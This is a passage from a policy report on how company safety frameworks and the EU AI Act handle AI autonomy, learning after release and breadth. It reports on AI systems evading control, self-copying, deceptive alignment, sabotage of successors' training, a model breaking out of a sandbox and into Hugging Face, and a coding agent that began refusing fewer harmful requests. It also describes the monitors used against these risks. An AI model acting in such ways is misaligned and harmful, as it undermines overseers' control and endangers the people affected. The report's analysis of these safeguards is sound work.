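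The profile measures breadth separately from autonomy, since none of the ten domains concerns acting without supervision. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes the definition for not stating whether performing on request is enough to qualify.

But the profile mixes breadth with adaptivity. Hendrycks and colleagues describe long-term memory storage as the ability to continually learn new information. A model that gained a good long-term memory could therefore score up to 10 points higher overall without being able to do any new kind of work.

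The total also depends heavily on how the dom ​ain scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired because it had no long-term memory, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain, so that strength in one can't make up for a severe weakness in another. One way to do this is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root. GPT-5's total would then be zero, because it scored zero for memory storage. If it had scored 1 out of 10 there, its total would be 49%.

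The score also depends on which domains are included. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half the weight to sensorimotor skill, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out. A chatbot with no sensorimotor skill could score at most 50% on that formula. GPT-5 would therefore meet a threshold just above 50% under the ordinary average but not under either alternative.

### Eighteen scales

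*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, 2025) combines domains with difficulty. It defines 18 scales for what a question demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person to answer. The last of these is close to what METR's time horizon measures.

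GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of a small group of people. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher than that level. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. As with time horizons, this 50% standard is much too low for anyone who needs to rely on the answers.

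Profiles like these can help predict failures. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple predictor on such ratings and gave it pairs of questions, one that a model had answered correctly and one that it had got wrong. The predictor identified which question the model had answered correctly about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 81% for kinds of task new to the predictor and 75% for new benchmarks.

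That could help testers of a general system, but the predictor estimates whether a model will succeed, and successfully answering a dangerous question may be worse than failing to answer it.

A measure of generality adds something to a measure of capability only if a model can be good at one thing and bad at another. *ADeLe* (2026), by the team that develops the 18 scales, discusses three statistical studies of whether models have separate abilities. One found three underlying abilities in language models, another found two, and the third found only one. The team thinks the studies disagree partly because they used different models. An ability that every model in a sample has, or that every model lacks, explains none of the differences between them, so the statistics can't detect it.

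*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, uses newer results for 21 models. For each group of scales, at least one model had passed level 5, which means graduate study or beyond for most fields of knowledge and at least 16 hours of work on the time scale. The best model can differ from scale to scale, so no single model had necessarily passed level 5 on all of them. The results exclude Claude models, images and tool use. No question is rated above 5, so higher scores are extrapolations, and the scales no longer measure the strongest models well.

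### Right once or right every time

A model that can do many kinds of task may not do them consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 families of four closely related questions. The researchers, who work at Google, ran each question six times on each of 18 models. From the results, they calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each question in a family four times.

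The questions cover four areas: mathematics and symbols, reasoning and language, spatial problems, and vision. With one try at the original question in each family, the 18 models averaged over 80% in every area. The last column below shows the number of areas where each model still reached 80% when it had to get all 16 answers right.

| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 correct | Areas at 80% or more |
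|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 0 |

The number of areas is only a rough guide because some contain few families, but the overall pattern is clear. Models that score similarly on a single try can differ widely when they have to be right every time. Opus trails Astra by under 7 percentage points on one try and by 29 when all 16 tries must be correct. Refusals account for about 4 points of Opus's shortfall.

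Some of the drop occurs because 16 tries offer more chances to fail than one. If Astra's errors were random, it would get all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. It does much better because it misses the same few questions nearly every time and rarely misses the rest. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

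Agent B's 60% could result from either fixed gaps or occasional slips. A tester can find a fixed gap by asking the right question once, but may need many tries to find an occasional slip.

Testers can easily miss even a fixed gap. In one family of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but the models had little trouble with the other three. A tester who picked one of the four at random to represent that skill would have had a three-in-four chance of missing the gap.

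Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the exam probably overstates how often models fail in ordinary use. The exam also doesn't show that models are less consistent than people. People who tried the original questions without tools were right 91% of the time. If their errors were random, they would get 16 in a row right only about a fifth of the time, but nobody tested them repeatedly.

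People and models also find different things hard. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, though people did best on the visual questions. Questions that all four human testers solved were no easier for the models than questions that one tester missed. Any curve that plots success against difficulty can therefore make a model look full of gaps when the difficulty scale reflects what people find hard.

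A model's settings can also change its apparent breadth. When Gemini 4 Carbon used less reasoning, its all-correct score in mathematics and symbols fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score in vision fell by only 3 points. A threshold on generality would have to specify how much reasoning a model may do during the test. Otherwise, a developer could stay below the threshold by choosing a low reasoning setting.

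### Is breadth itself dangerous?

Burden and Hernández-Orallo expect risk to rise with generality, partly because it takes longer to establish that a broad system is safe. The extra time is mainly spent on testing. A system that works in ten domains needs ten sets of tests instead of one. Testers who also want to check how it combines skills have 45 pairs of domains and 120 groups of three to consider. They can't test everything, so a broad system is more likely to have a dangerous ability that nobody has looked for.

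Breadth may also be dangerous in itself when a harm requires several skills at once. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a hypothetical "Self-Sustaining AI" that could operate indefinitely by itself, acquire resources and defend its existence. It would probably have to earn money, maintain computers and deal with people, so a system that could do only one of these would fail. The danger would come from combining breadth with autonomy, because a chatbot that could do all three only when asked would not sustain itself. Several narrow systems working together might also pose this danger.

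The main counterexample is a narrow biological model. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and say that such types of AI may arrive before AGI. A model that could only design viruses would score close to zero on their ten-domain profile, because biology is only part of the science section and the whole section is worth 2 points out of 100.

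Such a model would not meet their full definition of Pandemic AI, because it could design a pathogen but not produce one. But a skilled biologist could do the laboratory work, just as a chemist would have had to make the toxic molecules that the drug-discovery model listed. The model's narrowness gives little protection when its user has the missing skills. Someone without those skills might get more help from a general assistant that could explain each step, so how much breadth matters depends partly on the user.

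A low generality score is a poor reason to exempt a system from safety tests, because a specialized model can still be dangerous. Laws that single out general-purpose models need some other way to cover these systems. The score is more useful for deciding how many domains to test. The developer of a virus-design model could skip the hacking and persuasion tests, but the model would still have to pass the same biology test as one that can do all three.

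## What do AI companies' safety frameworks do about each property?

In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a frontier safety framework, a policy that states which abilities or uses of a model require which safeguards. All three gave autonomy its own threshold, but later dropped it and made autonomy part of their thresholds for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks, sabotage and automated AI research. Neither breadth nor learning after release has had a comparable threshold, although most companies promise to repeat their tests at intervals or when a model changes.

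### Autonomy as a separate category

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* came first, in September 2023, and sorted models into AI Safety Levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. A model could reach level 3 by making catastrophic misuse much easier, or by showing low-level autonomous abilities such as early signs that it could copy itself to other computers.

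The October 2024 version replaced self-copying with a threshold for automating AI research, which Anthropic split in two the following March. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines the two levels:

- **AI R&D-4:** the model can do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Anthropic would have to protect the model's weights from most thieves other than states, and make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own.
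- **AI R&D-5:** the model can dramatically accelerate AI progress. Its weights would need protection from states as well.

Testing for these abilities directly is hard, so Anthropic added an easier checkpoint as an early warning. It tested whether a model could complete a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks by itself. If a model failed, Anthropic could rule out both levels without further tests. If it passed, Anthropic would start testing for the full thresholds, publish an update and aim to have the stronger security nearly ready, but would not have to stop anything.

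OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published as a beta in December 2023, tracked "model autonomy" alongside cybersecurity, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It included autonomy because autonomy would let people run large-scale misuse that could adapt to obstacles and evade a shutdown, and because a model would need autonomy before it could steal its own weights, improve itself or acquire resources. At the highest of four levels, a model could survive and copy itself in the outside world with minimal instruction, or do AI research alone. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) had a similar threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented computers.

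These thresholds all concerned a system that might escape from its owners. Knight's order router would not have come close to meeting any of them, because it never left the systems where Knight had installed it.

### Why the companies dropped it

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. Under the new version, it tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with earlier technology, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Long-range autonomy" did not meet all these conditions, so OpenAI made it a research category, for which it develops tests and threat models but sets no threshold. It did the same with "autonomous replication and adaptation", where adaptation means changing tactics to stay running, not drifting because of what users do.

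The change matters more for harms outside the areas OpenAI tracks than for cyberattacks, which still have thresholds. An agent that could run a company's finances for a month without supervision would not cross any threshold unless it was also dangerous in biology, chemistry, hacking or AI research.

Google DeepMind replaced its autonomy domain in February 2025 with thresholds for "instrumental reasoning". These were based on whether a model understood its situation well enough, and could act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. The company's stated concern was deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its developers' aims. This concern is separate from how long a model can act autonomously, since a model that acted only briefly could still deceive its testers.

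In February 2026, before changing its safety policy, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, but acknowledged that this ability was getting harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

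Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Its main reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit the company to following the recommendations if other developers don't. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change from inside Anthropic, predicted that the move away from hard commitments would upset some people, but noted that the company had always been able to revise the policy.

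Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher threshold when it rewrote its framework. The remaining threshold for research automation is much higher, and Anthropic concedes that it may be sensible to add earlier ones that are easier to measure.

### Anthropic's current thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. Two of the policy's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and the other two involve autonomy.

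The threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" requires heavy reliance on the systems, extensive access for them, and a moderate capacity for autonomy and subterfuge. It applies only when these together make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first to systems used inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The policy does not quantify reliance, access or autonomy. A system must meet all the conditions, so a highly autonomous agent with no sensitive access is exempt, as is one with extensive access that cannot deceive anyone. That suits a threshold about sabotage, but it excludes accidents like Knight's.

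Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still uses the term "autonomy", calling misalignment in high-stakes settings "Autonomy threat model 1". Anthropic bases its case for safety partly on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and partly on monitoring, sandboxes and code review inside the company. The report raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported.

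The other threshold concerns automated research in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. The policy names energy, robotics, weapons and AI as examples, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research. A company can cross the threshold in either of two ways:

1. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
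2. It observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, and it is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

The doubling must be relative to both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to bring further acceleration if it continues.

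Doubling the rate of progress means doing two years' progress in one, so the yearly growth factor is squared. In the policy's example, developers normally use three times as much computation each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81

This is a much stronger condition than doubling the productivity of researchers, since twice the effort need not produce twice the progress.

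Only the replacement test requires autonomy. Anthropic would still cross the threshold if AI doubled the pace of progress as an assistant, with researchers approving every step. An agent could also do research alone for months without crossing it if the research was not very good.

The policy's reporting section does have one rule based directly on autonomous use. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and the report must cover any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". This is close to a usage threshold on autonomy, but crossing it requires only analysis and disclosure. The word "fully" is also a weak point, because having a researcher approve one decision a day might put a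 project outside this minimum.

### Meeting a threshold by forecast

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated that it had met the automated-research threshold. It did so in an amendment to its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing as basing the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's tests and risks dated one day earlier, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

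Both statements can be true, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. The policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, so the company met the threshold through the pace of progress.

Anthropic's view had changed quickly. In August it put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and SiliconANGLE noted that the company was less confident than before that it was below the threshold. Anthropic was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 had come from causes other than AI, but it thought its models had since become a key reason the faster trend continued. On 2 November it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It also admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

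METR had access to the private version of the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the private figures. In the policy's example, that would mean growth of about 76-fold in a year, compared with the 81-fold that counts as a doubling. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish the two. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

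Forecasts let Anthropic act earlier than benchmark results would, because those results arrive after the research that produced them. If Anthropic waited for a clear doubling in the data, its safeguards would come too late for the models that caused it. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because the filing does not give the future models, the expected acceleration or the date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

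A threshold on the company's overall progress also makes it unclear which model the extra duties apply to. The policy requires an external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the automated-research threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold but none of its existing models has, a strict reader could argue that the review is not yet required. Another clause avoids this problem by applying when Anthropic has developed a highly capable model *or will imminently do so*. If Anthropic is also clearly ahead of its competitors, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay its work if necessary.

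Anthropic's other plans at this threshold include ambitious security projects and an "eyes on everything" system, which would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. In the November filing, the company was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The policy allows Anthropic to pause but does not list a pause among its plans for this threshold.

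### OpenAI's Astra and the cybersecurity threshold

OpenAI's threshold for Critical, its highest cybersecurity level, covers one domain but includes autonomy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks "without human intervention". The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

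On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet this threshold. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, and found and used two unreported flaws in the process. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

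The threshold requires both skill and autonomy, so a model could fall short on either. A model that found the same flaws but needed an expert to choose every step might stay below Critical. That would make sense if the worry was a criminal with no expertise, but a government that employs hundreds of experts would find the model almost as useful as Astra.

OpenAI's safeguards address both the use of Astra for attacks and unauthorised actions by Astra itself. To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, while Sol refused 59% of the time. To control unauthorised actions, OpenAI added a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and behaviour and can stop a task. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may then have to review the action before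 the model continues. For customers using the model through their own software, the task simply stops.

OpenAI warns that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work unrelated to hacking, including long-running agent tasks. A threshold for one dangerous skill therefore limits Astra's autonomy in everything it does. This counts somewhat against separate thresholds, since OpenAI did not need an autonomy threshold to decide that Astra required more supervision. But an equally autonomous model that was poor at hacking would not have needed that supervision under this threshold.

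OpenAI's framework is changing. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company's monitoring had not covered every training run and internal use that involved tools. The new rule requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it covers any use that involves tools. If the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the work it checks.

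That rule combines a capability threshold with a usage threshold, because it depends on both how strong the model is and whether it has tools. In August OpenAI promised to revise the *Preparedness Framework* to reflect the environments models operate in, but two weeks later it still used the existing definition of Critical for Astra. In November the company introduced safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. The company also began requiring a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

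### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has thresholds for models that greatly accelerate AI research or automate the work of a whole research team. At these levels, the company considers both misuse and the risk that a model will act without direction. The company also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of such models, a step similar to Anthropic's reporting rule for autonomous research.

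Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025) keeps "advanced autonomy" as a tracked category, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. A model can reach the High level by completing a range of general tasks that would take a person several days, while correcting complex errors along the way. This threshold measures capability by task length, so it has the same measurement problems as METR's time horizon, including the choice of success rate. It would also miss the online shop's refund model, which does thousands of short jobs with nobody checking.

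xAI took a different approach to loss of control in its August 2025 *Risk Management Framework*. It set a limit on dishonesty, requiring a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. This is one of the few numerical thresholds in any framework, but it measures a tendency, and a model with no autonomy at all could fail it. The limit is also very lenient.

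Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) starts from catastrophic outcomes involving cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and assesses whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause them. One of the cyber outcomes is automating an attack on a well-protected company network from start to finish, so autonomy again appears within a risk domain, here cybersecurity.

### Rules for learning after release

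Most companies treat change after release as a reason to test again. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies and finds that they commonly call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. For adaptivity, it matters what triggers the later tests, and whether a model learning from its users would trigger them.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required preliminary tests of new models and repeat tests of existing ones. A model needed full testing if it had improved as much as it would from four times the training computation, or if six months of fine-tuning and better ways of using it had accumulated. Anthropic counted months because it had no better way to measure the second kind of improvement. It had previously used a three-month interval, but found that this encouraged rushed tests. The policy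 also left a safety margin in case customers fine-tuned a model after testing or thieves modified it.

These rules concern improvements that people make deliberately, but they would incidentally have caught some learning too, because the six-month limit applied whatever had caused the change. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework similarly aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Microsoft's framework calls for a check every six months.

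Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy fits drifting models less well. Its regular Risk Reports cover every model in public use, so they would eventually cover a drifting model. An earlier analysis is due when Anthropic publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or when it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. A public model might start refusing far fewer harmful requests, as the coding agent did once it had its own notes to read. Anthropic would not have deployed anything new, and the model would not necessarily be more capable, so the company could wait up to six months for the next report. A model on Composer's five-hour retraining cycle could go through more than 850 versions in that time.

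OpenAI's 2025 framework comes closest to covering the decision to let a system learn. It applies again when a significant change in how the company deploys a model makes the earlier safety reports unreliable, such as allowing fine-tuning or adding major features. Turning on long-term memory could reasonably count as such a change. But the framework treats this as a single event and doesn't limit how much the system's behaviour may change afterwards. This is probably because the companies wrote these policies for models that don't learn after deployment.

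### Rules for breadth

A model's generality mostly determines whether a framework covers it. Microsoft screens its models on general-purpose abilities such as reasoning, planning and software engineering, then tests the strongest ones for dangerous skills. Safeguards depend on what those tests find in each domain. Meta limits its framework to advanced general-purpose models, which would exclude a specialised drug-discovery program even if it suggested highly toxic compounds.

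Anthropic's automated-research threshold measures breadth indirectly. A model that could replace every research scientist and engineer would have to be good at many kinds of work, from designing experiments to repairing computer clusters. The threshold's alternative test uses progress in "aggregate capabilities", which combines results from different tasks. But a model could raise that total by getting much better at a few tasks, so a higher total does not show that the model has become broader.

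Companies revise their frameworks often (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026), so some of the older texts in this table may be out of date.

| Company and version | Autonomy | Learning after release | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Part of the misalignment and automated-research thresholds; autonomous internal research triggers reporting | No threshold; a report every 3–6 months | No threshold; needed to replace a whole research staff |
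| OpenAI, April 2025, with later safeguards | Part of the Critical cybersecurity and AI self-improvement thresholds; long-range autonomy is a research category | No threshold; new assessment after major deployment changes | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Part of the AI-research thresholds | No threshold; repeated testing | No threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Separate threshold, based partly on task length | No threshold; a check every six months | No threshold; used to select models for closer testing |
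| xAI, August 2025 | No direct threshold; a limit on dishonesty | No threshold | No threshold |
| Meta, February 2025 | Part of the cyberattack outcomes | No threshold | No threshold; limits which models the framework covers |

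## What do AI laws do about each property?

The European Union's AI Act mentions autonomy, adaptivity and generality, but sets no level of autonomy or adaptivity at which extra duties begin. It does have special rules for general-purpose models, though regulators judge generality mainly by how much compute went into training. California and New York also rely on compute. Singapore's guidance for AI agents deals directly with autonomy, but it is voluntary. None of these limits how far a system's behaviour may drift after release, although the EU lets companies plan and assess some changes in advance.

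### How the EU AI Act uses the three properties

The *EU AI Act* (2024) defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Such a system operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Adaptiveness is therefore optional, so a model that doesn't change after deployment still counts. The autonomy condition excludes few systems, since a chatbot and a driverless car both have some autonomy. The inference condition excludes more. Knight's order router followed rules that programmers had written by hand, so it would probably fall outside the Act however much autonomy Knight gave it.

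The EU AI Act makes generality part of a binding test. An AI model counts as general-purpose if it shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its provider, usually the company that developed it, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including safety evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity. Under Article 51, a model can enter this class in two ways. It can have "high-impact capabilities", which means that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Or the European Commission, which enforces these rules, can decide that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. For that decision, Annex XIII lists seven criteria:

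- the number of parameters
- the size or quality of the training data
- the training compute, or the cost, time or energy of training
- the types of input and output
- test results, including how many tasks the model can do without more training, how well it can learn new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and its tools
- its reach among businesses
- the number of registered end-users

All three properties appear together in one item on the list. The Commission must take them into account, but the annex gives them no weights or minimum levels. The annex sets a figure only for reach. The Commission presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

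The annex uses "adaptability" to mean the ability to learn "new, distinct tasks", as in ARC-AGI-3, rather than lasting change after release, which is the sense used in the definition of an AI system.

### Why compute dominates

The Commission presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes compute as one of several relevant approximations of capability and the figure as an initial threshold. It recommends adding benchmarks that strongly predict generality, capability and systemic risk.

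The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the presumption's compute threshold or learning that it will. The duty can arise before training ends, because companies allocate computing power in advance. Only compute can trigger this duty unless the Commission adds other measures.

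A company can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, citing evidence such as benchmark results and expected tool use. The company has to make the case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on its safeguards in this argument, because the Commission treats those as ways to manage a systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none.

Suppose one company trains a chatbot with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, gives it no tools and never lets it learn from users. Another trains a model with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, then runs it for months as an agent with a memory and access to customers' accounts. The Commission presumes that the chatbot poses a systemic risk. To treat the agent the same way, it would have to notice and designate the agent, or show that the agent's capabilities matched those of the most advanced models.

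The European Commission acknowledges in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that some smaller models could pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and lets it act. The Commission can designate such models as posing systemic risk, but officials have to find them first.

The compute threshold can also become too low, because it stays at 10<sup>25</sup> until the Commission changes it, while the standard for "most advanced" rises as AI improves. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, and warned that the threshold might soon stop identifying the right companies.

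### Compute as a sign of generality

The Commission uses a lower figure to identify general-purpose models in the first place. Its guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. They describe this as typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. A common rule of thumb shows how much data that means:

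training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

10<sup>23</sup> ≈ 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> × tokens

tokens ≈ 17 trillion

The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but prefers it because it is a single number that companies can easily estimate. The Commission treats language as a sign of breadth because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

The test allows exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training used 10<sup>24</sup> operations, while a smaller model can qualify if it performs a wide range of tasks. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

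The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models leave out narrow but dangerous models. A model that only designs viruses would not be general-purpose, however much compute its training used. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output, but the Commission can apply the annex only to general-purpose models. The virus model could still come under the Act's rules for high-risk uses, but those depend on its purpose, and research software may be exempt.

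### When a modified model becomes a new one

The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run, however its original provider later changes it. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and, for a systemic-risk model, assess the risks continuously. These duties therefore continue if the model learns after release, but no set amount of change requires a full new evaluation.

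When another company modifies the model, that company becomes the provider of the modified version if

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used for the original model

For an original model that used 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the modification would need more than 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large. It expects a change on this scale to alter the model significantly, but much smaller changes can affect safety. The coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests once it had a file of notes, but it had no new training, so its modification would count as zero operations.

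A running total of compute could eventually reflect learning that changes a model's weights. Suppose a company has used 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations on a model and retrains it every five hours, as Cursor does with Composer. If each retraining used 10<sup>21</sup> operations, the total would reach 10<sup>25</sup> after 1,000 cycles, or about seven months. Under the guidelines, companies should monitor compute throughout a model's life, but Recital 111 describes the total as compute used before deployment, so a company might dispute the sum. Either way, the total would measure how much training had happened, not whether the model had become less safe.

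### The Code of Practice

Companies can follow a voluntary code to show they are meeting their duties under the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the code's safety chapter requires them to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Companies must also look for other systemic risks.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists possible sources of these risks. Some are capabilities, such as operating autonomously, learning new tasks adaptively, planning over long periods and evading human oversight. Others are propensities, or tendencies, such as pursuing goals that people did not intend, resisting changes to those goals and performing unreliably. It also lists the model's circumstances, such as its tools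 and the level of human oversight.

The code distinguishes what a model can do alone from how closely people supervise it, which Annex XIII does not. The code doesn't set a threshold for either, and each company defines its own levels of acceptable risk, much as it does in a frontier safety framework.

The code handles change after release better than most company policies do. Companies agree to update their safety report when a model's capabilities, propensities or circumstances change materially, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models. If a model started refusing fewer requests, the company could therefore have to update its report even if the model had become no more capable. But the company would have to notice the change, and it has some discretion over what counts as material.

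### High-risk systems that keep learning

The Act also regulates AI by use. It classes systems as high-risk if they help make decisions in areas such as hiring and education, or perform safety functions in certain regulated products. Generality matters little here, and a system that does a single job can face strict requirements. But a system for one of the listed uses may not count as high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural task.

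Article 14 requires human oversight of these systems in proportion to their risk, level of autonomy and context of use. It also sets a firm rule that nobody may act on a match from a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions in areas such as policing. This rule limits autonomy without requiring anyone to measure how long the system can work alone.

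For adaptivity, the Act relies on planning. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". In outline:

substantial modification = unplanned change + (effect on compliance *or* new purpose)

Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for a change that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the original assessment must have covered the change. The documentation must also explain how the system will remain compliant. A separate rule covers feedback loops, such as when a hiring tool learns from its own biased shortlists.

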